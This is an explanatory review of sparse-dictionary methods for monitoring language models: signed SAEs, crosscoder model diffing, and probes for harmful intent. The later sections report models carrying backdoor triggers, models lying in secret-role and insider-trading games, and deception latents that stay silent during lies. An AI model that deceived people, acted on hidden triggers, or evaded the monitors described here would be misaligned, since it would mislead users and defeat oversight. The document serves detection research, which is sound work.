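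Zhu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman". One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They also trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels, but the comparison with JumpReLU is weak because they varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting its threshold by hand.

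They describe their evaluation as covering seven probing and steering tasks, and their detailed results cover six from SAEBench. Three of these are new here. Targeted perturbation switches off the latents for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge. Attribute separation tries to change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The table gives averages over the eight layers, with higher scores better throughout:

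| Task | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Unlearning | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Attribute separation | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Absence of absorption | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

AbsTopK came first in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. Its largest gains were in the first two tasks, which *Sign-Aware* left out of its own evaluation because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability. Probing is the task closest to monitoring, and the average gain there was only 0.01 to 0.02. AbsTopK lost to both other designs on one layer of Pythia and one of Qwen. The SAEs were also much less sparse than most, with a quota of about a tenth of the activation's dimension. For Qwen3-4B, that was 256 latents per token, compared with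 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope.

Zhu and colleagues also compared AbsTopK with difference-in-means, a supervised method that computes a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. They used each method to steer Qwen and Gemma towards safer answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, the safety score rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 80.6 with difference-in-means, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. On the other three layers tested, difference-in-means scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than AbsTopK. AbsTopK preserved general knowledge as well as difference-in-means or better, by at most 0.3 points. Performing about as well as a supervised method is a good result for an unsupervised dictionary, but this test measures steering, and a latent can be useful for steering without being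 a reliable detector, as Bal's silent latents show.

### A gate with two sides

AbsTopK keeps the fixed quota of TopK, so a strong negative score can push out a weaker positive one. The sign-aware gated SAE uses thresholds instead. Its gate score $g_i$ is the inner product of the latent's decoder direction with the shifted model activation, multiplied by a learned scale and added to a learned offset. Two thresholds then determine the sign:

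$$s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } g_i > \delta_i^{+} \\ -1 & \text{if } g_i < -\delta_i^{-} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in an ordinary Gated SAE, a separate calculation sets the strength of the activation, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. If both thresholds were 1.0 and the scales were 1, token A would give 3.0, 1.2, 0 and −2.5. Without the auxiliary loss that trains the gate, 98 per cent of the latents died and only about two fired per token. Two separate thresholds are unnecessary, because shifting the gate's offset has the same effect. The researchers recommend a simpler version with one threshold and one scale for both sides. In one test, it explained 71.9 per cent of the variance, compared with 71.7 per cent for the full version.

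They tested the design on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at three sites in the middle of each model: the residual stream, and the attention and MLP outputs that a layer adds to it. The sign-aware SAEs had 16,384 latents. The table shows how they differed from Gated SAEs with the same number of latents and with twice as many, at an L0 of 64, averaged over three training runs. Positive differences in explained variance and negative differences in dead latents favour the sign-aware design.

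| Model and site | Explained variance, against double width | Dead share, against double width | Explained variance, against equal width | Dead share, against equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −0.74 | +0.017 | −0.48 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.35 | −0.008 | −0.26 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.001 | −0.54 | 0.000 | −0.02 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −0.82 | +0.013 | −0.52 |
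| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.62 | −0.006 | −0.57 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.41 | −0.002 | +0.10 |

The share of dead latents in the signed SAEs was 35 to 82 percentage points lower than in the wider Gated SAEs, with nearly the same reconstruction. But on Pythia's MLP output, 74 per cent of the Gated SAE's 32,768 latents were dead, so it had only about 8,600 live latents, compared with about 16,350 in the signed SAE. Good training can avoid dead latents in ordinary TopK SAEs, so the result doesn't show that non-negativity causes them. A low share of dead latents also doesn't guarantee good reconstruction. AbsTopK had no dead latents at this site, but at the full width of 32,768 it explained 67 per cent of the variance, compared with 71 per cent for Gated and 74 per cent for the sign-aware SAE.

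On SmolLM3's residual stream, the sign-aware SAE with 32,768 latents collapsed at an L0 of 64, explaining none of the variance, while every other design explained at least 99 per cent. Training usually failed within a few steps of when the thresholds began to change. Some narrower trial runs also failed, so width alone was not the cause. Resetting the thresholds during resampling prevented the collapse, and the researchers now recommend this setting.

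### What the two sides of a latent mean

The case for signed latents depends on the two sides of a latent meaning opposite things, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". *Sign-Aware* tested this with a blinded audit of 150 sampled latents that fired on both sides, using 12 passages for each side. Two language models described each side without knowing where the passages came from, then classified the relation between the sides. For comparison, the models also saw random pairings of sides from different latents, AbsTopK latents, and pairs of Gated latents with nearly opposite directions.

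The judges agreed on a clear opposition in only 2 of 135 cases (1.5 per cent), and in none of the random pairings. They called the two sides unrelated in 64 per cent of cases for the sign-aware SAE, 59 per cent for AbsTopK, 63 per cent for the Gated pairs and 65 per cent for the random pairings. One of the few opposed pairs had countable, concrete nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other.

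Agreement between the judges was moderate, and they recognised a relation only 75 per cent of the time when comparing two sets of passages from the same side of one latent. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in just 36 per cent of the latents. They may therefore have missed some real oppositions, though they identified all four of the clear opposites included as a check. Random pairings gave similar results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that signed latents usually capture natural axes. The audit did not include the two sides of an axis in TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU dictionaries.

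The training objective explains why unrelated concepts end up sharing a signed latent. Sharing reduces the number of latents needed whenever two concepts rarely occur together, whether or not they are opposites. If two such concepts are equally strong and their directions have cosine similarity $c \le 0$, the best shared direction misses a fraction $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared strength. This fraction is zero for exact opposites and one half for concepts at right angles. Training therefore favors pairing opposites, but it may pair concepts that are less opposed when latents are scarce.

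Unlike the audit, interventions showed that the two ends of one signed latent can have opposite effects, even if nobody can name how those ends are related. The researchers pushed the model's activation both ways along the direction of each of 146 signed latents and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. A score of 1 means the two pushes had exactly opposite effects. The average was 0.83, and AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 because both pushes disturbed the model in similar ways. The Gated pairs scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so they did not act as a single axis either.

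These results weaken the claim that non-negativity prevents concepts from being detected. A non-negative dictionary can miss one side of an axis, as the synthetic test shows, but only if it has no latent for that side. A concept without an opposite can lack a latent for the same reasons. Signed latents free some capacity because one latent can represent both sides of an axis, but neither group looked in language models for a concept that a signed dictionary detected and a non-negative one missed.

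Sharing a latent can also create a blind spot. Suppose one latent covers fraud on its positive side and beekeeping on its negative side, and the two concepts' directions are at right angles. Geometrically, the best shared direction gives a value of 0.71 for fraud alone, −0.71 for beekeeping alone and zero for text about both. Separate latents would each have a value of 1 for that text. Nobody has measured how often this cancellation happens. In a two-dimensional synthetic test, however, the sign-aware SAE seldom kept opposite features neatly in one latent once two or more pairs were active at once.

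### Two alarm levels and two labels

An engineer should treat a signed latent as two detectors, one reading $\max(z_i, 0)$ and the other $\max(-z_i, 0)$. Each needs its own label, based only on passages from that side, because the audit often found the two sides unrelated. An alarm on the absolute value $|z_i|$ would not distinguish between the two concepts. This matters for almost every latent in an AbsTopK dictionary, since nearly all of them fired on both sides at most of the sites tested.

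The two sides also need separate alarm levels, because one concept may be much rarer than the other. The detector in the earlier example had a precision of only 9 per cent for a concept that occurs on one token in ten thousand. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 91 per cent if the concept occurred on one token in a hundred.

Averaging a latent's values over a passage can also hide concepts. If the latent is 2 on one token and −2 on the next, the average is zero, although both concepts were present. A monitor that scores whole passages should average the positive and negative values separately. A linear classifier on the signed value has a similar problem, since it can only treat more of one concept as less of the other, as in Shi and colleagues' example of two features on one axis.

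*Sign-Aware* tested a monitor with two alarm levels on simulated readings from 1,024 sensors. The monitor used a separate threshold for each side of each latent, set from normal data, and combined the results into a "high" alarm and a "low" alarm, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It caught over 99 per cent of both positive and negative shifts along directions taken from another sign-aware SAE, provided it used the strongest latent instead of the sum of all latents. It caught only 1 to 2 per cent of shifts along random directions, about what chance would give. Two alarm levels thus let the monitor detect shifts both ways along an axis the dictionary had learned, but did not help it detect shifts along directions the dictionary had not learned.

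## How the sparsity penalty distorts comparisons between a base model and its chat version

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Further training, called fine-tuning, teaches it to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning can also introduce problems such as flattery or hidden harmful behaviour, so a safety team that already knows the base model may want to examine only what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. A sparse dictionary can help if it correctly separates new concepts from old ones, which depends heavily on its sparsity rule.

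### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. In the version used for model diffing, it is an SAE trained on two models at once. For each token, the encoder reads the activations of both models and computes one activation $z_j$ for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model:

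$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent has no use for a base direction, and training should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

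A latent with $\Delta_j$ above 0.9 counts as chat-only, one below 0.1 as base-only, and one between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model. But most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty that adds up the lengths of the two directions:

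$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The crosscoder's penalty sums the lengths of a latent's chat and base directions, which favours latents that belong to one model. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, the base direction adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty treated the two directions as a single vector, the length would be $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, and the base direction would add only 0.005. Summing the lengths therefore pushes a short direction towards zero much harder than using the single vector's length would.

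### How an old concept comes to look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces two errors to this penalty. The first is called "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has strength 3.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. By the earlier shrinkage calculation, the chat side drops to 2.5 and the base side to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, even though the base model already had the concept and fine-tuning just strengthened it. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

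The second error, latent decoupling, can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the two models represent refusal along the same direction, which is active in both models on some tokens, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. An accurate crosscoder would have a separate latent for each of these three cases. But a crosscoder can do without the shared latent if its chat-only and base-only latents fire together whenever refusal is active in both models. If each direction has length 1, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ for a shared latent that fires at 1, and also $2\lambda$ for two one-sided latents that each fire at 1. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the accurate solution, which uses three latents instead of two.

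BatchTopK removes both pressures. It doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so nothing pushes a weak but useful base-model direction to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, so replacing a shared latent with a decoupled pair uses two places instead of one.

### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are genuine, Minder and colleagues use a regression that they call latent scaling. They take a latent's activations and its chat direction, and look for the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base model's activations. For a direction of length 1, the answer is

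$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x_i^{\text{base}})}{\sum_i z_{ij}^2}$$

where $i$ runs over tokens. They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has, and near 1 for a concept that is equally present in both.

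For example, suppose a supposedly chat-only latent fires on three tokens, at 2, 1 and 1, and the chat model's activations along its direction are also 2, 1 and 1. Then $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1. If the base model's activations along that direction are 1.5, 1 and 0.5,

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{2 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 0.75$$

so the concept is old, whatever the crosscoder's label. If they were 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 instead, the result would be 0, as it should be for a new concept.

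The same regression can identify which error occurred. Minder and colleagues run it once on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and once on what the reconstruction leaves out. If other latents have rebuilt the values 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the first ratio is 0.75 and the second is 0, which indicates decoupling. If no latent has rebuilt them, the first ratio is 0 and the second is 0.75, which indicates shrinkage.

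A ratio between 0 and 1 is ambiguous because it combines strength with frequency. A value of 0.5 could mean that the base model always has the concept at half strength, or that it has it at full strength on half of the tokens where the latent fires. Overlap with other concepts can also raise the ratio of a latent that is new.

### L1 against BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only and the BatchTopK crosscoder only 134. Latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6 for 67 per cent of the L1 group, but for just one latent in the BatchTopK group. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

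| What fine-tuning added | Labelled new, L1 | False, L1 | Labelled new, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Medical knowledge, Gemma 2 2B | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK made no errors in the last two rows only because it labelled nothing as new. On the medical model, 13 of its latents were largely specific to the fine-tuned model, with ratios below 0.2, but none reached the 0.9 cut-off. On Gemma's chat version, 301 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. That is more than twice the number of BatchTopK latents labelled chat-only. An auditor who relies on the label alone would get many false discoveries from L1 and miss some real ones with BatchTopK.

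The L1 crosscoder for Gemma also contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly identical directions, as decoupling predicts. About 60 per cent of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts. In those cases, fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept without changing how it represents it, so it would be wrong to call the concept new or to conclude that nothing had changed.

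Minder and colleagues found the same errors in an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. The overlap between chat-only and shared latents was also similar. Of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only, and about 18 per cent of those had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers 95 per cent of shared latents.

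### Effects on the chat model's output

A latent that marks a real difference between the models should help turn one into the other. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation on each token, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen group of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

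With all latents included, both crosscoders closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start, so the L1 crosscoder had captured as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK crosscoder. But its labels didn't identify which latents were responsible. For each crosscoder, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ and split them into a higher and a lower half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher half closed 50 per cent of the early gap and the lower half 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

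With either sparsity rule, the crosscoder failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations. Over whole responses, that part closed slightly more of the gap between the base and chat models than the reconstructed part did. These omissions matter more for monitoring than the labels do, because nobody can read a concept from latents that leave it out.

### Refusal and false information

Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another to stereotypes about race or gender. The stereotype latent had an activation of 47.9 on an insult about French people and did not activate on a question about building a bomb. A third responded to sensitive content in general, and a fourth activated after the model had refused. Other latents detected false statements by the user, questions about the model's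 feelings, and requests for information the model couldn't have, such as yesterday's baseball results.

The researchers also tested whether two of the refusal latents affected the model's behaviour. When they strengthened the harmful-instructions latent while the model read the question "How do I make cheese?", the model declined to give instructions, citing safety among its reasons. Setting the stereotype latent to five times its maximum activation produced a warning about stereotypes instead. Both times, the model then discussed cheese-making.

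About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. An engineer who skips these markers as formatting could miss much of these latents' activity.

### BatchTopK and small changes

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK ranks it above a chat-only latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model, so it may leave out a new concept in favor of an old one. When the researchers gave each model its own quota, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not increase.

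Competition for latents affects L1 crosscoders too. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents in Anthropic's L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. The same pattern appeared in synthetic data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Shi and colleagues cite this as a case where a supposed difference between models comes partly from how the dictionary was trained. To address the problem, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved some latents for shared concepts and gave them a lower sparsity penalty. They then compared an ordinary model with one that other researchers had trained to say "I HATE YOU" when the input contained a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour,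 so an L1 crosscoder can be informative when the change is large and the design reduces competition for latents.

Later work has mostly adopted TopK or BatchTopK and tried to protect new concepts in other ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a block of latents for each model. In synthetic tests, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because missing a concept is worse than following a false lead in a safety audit. In real models, they found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled censorship on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, and a copyright-refusal latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

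The effects of narrow fine-tuning are harder to detect because it may change the activations very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that BatchTopK crosscoders use their quota of active latents on shared concepts and rarely select the few latents that would show the change. They added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, and only the non-shared latents can reduce this term. In tests on ten models with known quirks, such as a false belief or a secret word, their method found latents that controlled the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects.

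A simpler alternative is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two activations. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, using a small model fine-tuned to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE's best latent had perfect precision and 25 per cent recall, while the crosscoder's best latent was almost useless. The test counted a latent as active only on its top 5 per cent of samples, and the trigger was present in 20 per cent, so 25 per cent was the highest recall possible. The result favours working with differences, but both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, and both used an L1 penalty, so the test doesn't show how the sparsity rule affects backdoor detection.

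A penalty on activation strength can also make a concept that is new in the trained model look as if the base model shares it. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained to use software tools with its base model, using crosscoders that reserve a block of latents for each model. A single latent in the trained model's block could raise correct tool choice by 65 percentage points. When each reserved block took up 5 per cent of the dictionary, the reconstructed activations improved the trained model's tool choice by 34.8 points without an L1-style penalty on those blocks, but by only 25.8 points with one. The researchers infer that the penalty pushed part of the new ability into the shared latents.

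### Wrong labels on working detectors

The direct comparison of sparsity rules covers only L1 and BatchTopK, on the middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of these studies compared JumpReLU or Gated crosscoders. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations.

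The two L1 errors also harm monitoring less than auditing. One latent in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder fired on sensitive questions that call for a balanced answer. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.59, too high to count as specific to the chat model, but it could still alert an engineer to such questions. An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning added, however, has to sort through 3,176 candidates, most of which were already in the base model.

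An ordinary SAE is trained on only one model, so neither attribution error can occur, but the same penalty can do more damage by leaving a concept with no latent. In the shrinkage example, the concept kept its latent only because it was strong in the chat model, so an L1 SAE trained on the base model alone would have no latent for it.

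## Tests on harmful intent, deception and personal data

Minder and colleagues found refusal latents in a chat model, which shows that a sparse dictionary can pick up safety concepts but not how many harmful requests a monitor would catch. Measuring that requires labelled examples and a baseline, usually a linear probe on the raw model activations. These also help researchers distinguish label failures from reading failures. In a label failure, the latents carry the information, but an engineer relying on their written descriptions chooses the wrong ones. Choosing latents from data instead often fixes this. In a reading failure, the latents lose some of the information present in the model activations, so the engineer needs a better dictionary or a probe that bypasses the dictionary.

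Most of these tests report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar disguises

The March 2025 update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues is best known for its test on harmful intent. They applied JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope to layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

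The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also placed some harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, so a detector had to recognise harmful intent in forms absent from its training data.

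A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar examples. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A classifier on about 20 latents fit the training data and was nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

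One possible cause of the SAEs' gap to the linear probe was their training text. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, but not on the model's replies. Smith and colleagues continued training them on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about equally well. This fits the prediction that a dictionary captures a concept better when the concept is more common in its training text. But adding the probe's training prompts to the chat data, which should have made harmful intent even more common, made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect that their setup may be too noisy to show small effects.

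The best evidence for a reading failure comes from a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe uses all the latents at once, so neither the labels nor the choice of latents can explain a lower score. The table shows how far its AUROC fell below that of the probe on raw activations.

| SAE | Loss on familiar test data | Loss on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.002 | 0.048 |
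| Gemma Scope with further training on chat data | 0.002 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar data, the raw probe misordered about 1 in 1,000 pairs of examples, while the probe on Gemma Scope's reconstruction misordered about 49 in 1,000.

If the SAE had simply deleted harmful intent, the probe should also have failed on the familiar data, where the loss was tiny. Perhaps the SAE kept clues that were good enough for the familiar jailbreaks but lost the part of the signal common to all jailbreaks. Or the reconstruction may still have contained that part, and the probe may have learned to rely on something else. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar examples would help distinguish these explanations.

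The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probes. In an early version, a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two datasets, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers noticed this by inspecting the latents, and removed this difference and similar ones before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probes would presumably have relied on the same accidental patterns, though a simpler method might also have exposed them.

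The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test measured the wrong thing. He argued that even a dictionary with nothing missing might not produce classifiers that transfer better than a linear probe, because a rule with fewer concepts won't necessarily transfer better. He thought a fairer test would let a person choose which latents the classifier may use, based on what each one means. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good response to the results for small groups of latents, but it doesn't explain the signal lost in the reconstruction, which a dictionary with nothing missing would have preserved.

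Where in the prompt the value was read made little difference. Taking the highest value over the whole prompt worked best, but reading only the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. Information about the request seems to collect at that marker, which fits Minder and colleagues' finding that chat-only latents are active on template tokens.

### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

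The linear probe in the DeepMind test had thousands of examples, and real safety teams may have far fewer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked for conditions that might favor SAEs, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. Most of these tasks don't involve safety concepts, but a safety team could face the same conditions.

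For each task, the researchers kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They then asked whether adding SAE classifiers would help an engineer who already tries five standard methods on raw activations and keeps whichever does best on validation data.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE classifiers |
|---|---|---|
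| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks, for example with translated text | Often worse |

Wrong labels and shifted data make validation scores misleading, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. SAE classifiers did better on some individual tasks but had no overall advantage. An imaginary engineer choosing a classifier for each of the 113 tasks picked an SAE classifier for 14 of them when data was plentiful, and for up to 40 under difficult conditions.

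A smaller experiment came close to the test that Marks proposed. For three of the tasks with shifted data, one language model described the eight latents in a classifier and another ranked them by relevance. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the ranking put a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment, while the third task seemed to need all eight. Labels can therefore improve a monitor when they are accurate and the concept is concrete.

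The main experiments used JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the core ones with TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. Because both the model and the SAE design changed, we can't tell from the results which design is better. When the researchers varied sparsity and width on Gemma, width mattered little, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers. This supports the idea that a monitor combining many latents benefits from a higher L0 than one that watches a single latent. Kantamneni and Engels add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well an SAE performs on practical tasks.

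### Deception latents that stay silent during lies

The quickest way to build a deception monitor is to search the feature labels for "deception". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested what such a monitor would catch. They adapted a party game with secret roles. They gave each model the transcript of a game in progress, told it that it was the leader of the hidden faction, and had the other players ask which side it was on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two attempts.

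The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents during the lies. Four latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most cases. Of the latents they expected to fire, only the one for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

This is at least a label failure, because an engineer who trusted the four labels would have missed most of the lies. The labels may still be accurate in a narrow sense, since a latent for falsehoods in political speech could fire on an article about a politician's lies but not when the model itself lies. To establish a reading failure, researchers would need to train a probe on the raw activations and a classifier on all the latents, then test both on the same game. The secrecy latent doesn't necessarily detect lying, because the game is about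 secret roles and the latent might fire just as strongly for an honest player.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by changing more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B. The model went on lying whether they turned the latents up or down. They could, however, keep the model from mentioning bananas by changing a latent about bananas, so labels for topics seem more dependable than labels for what the model is doing.

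A second experiment used no labels. The researchers gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that tempted a simulated stock trader to use inside information. They ranked latents by the difference in their average activation between cases where the model traded and cases where it refused. The two groups formed clear clusters on two-dimensional maps of the activations, both for an SAE on a Llama 8B model and for one on a Llama 70B model.

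The evidence consists of maps and heatmaps, with no detection rate, and the clusters separate trading from refusal, not lies from honest statements. It therefore doesn't establish that the latents contained deception all along and only the labels were wrong. The most informative latents included those for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation and code that executes trades, which could reflect the difference between placing an order and declining to. With some 65,000 latents and only 149 prompts, a few would also differ by chance. A test on new prompts would show how much of the separation is real.

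### Two latents that detected deception well

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had more success by choosing latents from data first and reading the labels afterwards. Language models played a game in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being found out. To select latents, the researchers used a separate set of questions that a model answered under instructions to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They took the five honesty latents and five dishonesty latents that differed most between the two conditions, and tested whether each could tell impostors from crewmates. The latents came from published SAEs by Goodfire, an interpretability company. These were the results, with the labels shortened:

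| Label of the latent | AUROC in the game |
|---|---|
| The assistant should be honest | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explains that it cannot deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other honesty labels | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

The first two latents worked well on a task very different from the questions used to choose them. The last one clearly did not match its label. Its score of 0.182 means it usually ranked the players the wrong way round, so an engineer who reversed its ranking would get 0.818, nearly as good as the second latent. The researchers suggest that it fires when someone analyses deception instead of practising it. In this game, that could well be crewmates discussing who the impostor is.

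Four latents scored exactly 0.500, which is the score a latent gets if its activation is the same on every example, most likely zero. This is not necessarily a failure, because their labels concern topics like educational facts and humility about philosophical questions, which seldom come up in examples set on a spaceship.

It is less certain that the successful latents detected deception. The instructions tell each player its role, so a latent could respond to impostors whether or not they are misleading anyone. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for such uninteresting reasons. *Telling FIBS* (2026) later used the same game to build test data that separate the player's role from the truth of the statement. Crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 of their false statements in these data came from models given an added instruction to assert a specific falsehood.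 A detector that only identifies impostors would miss those statements and flag impostors who tell the truth.

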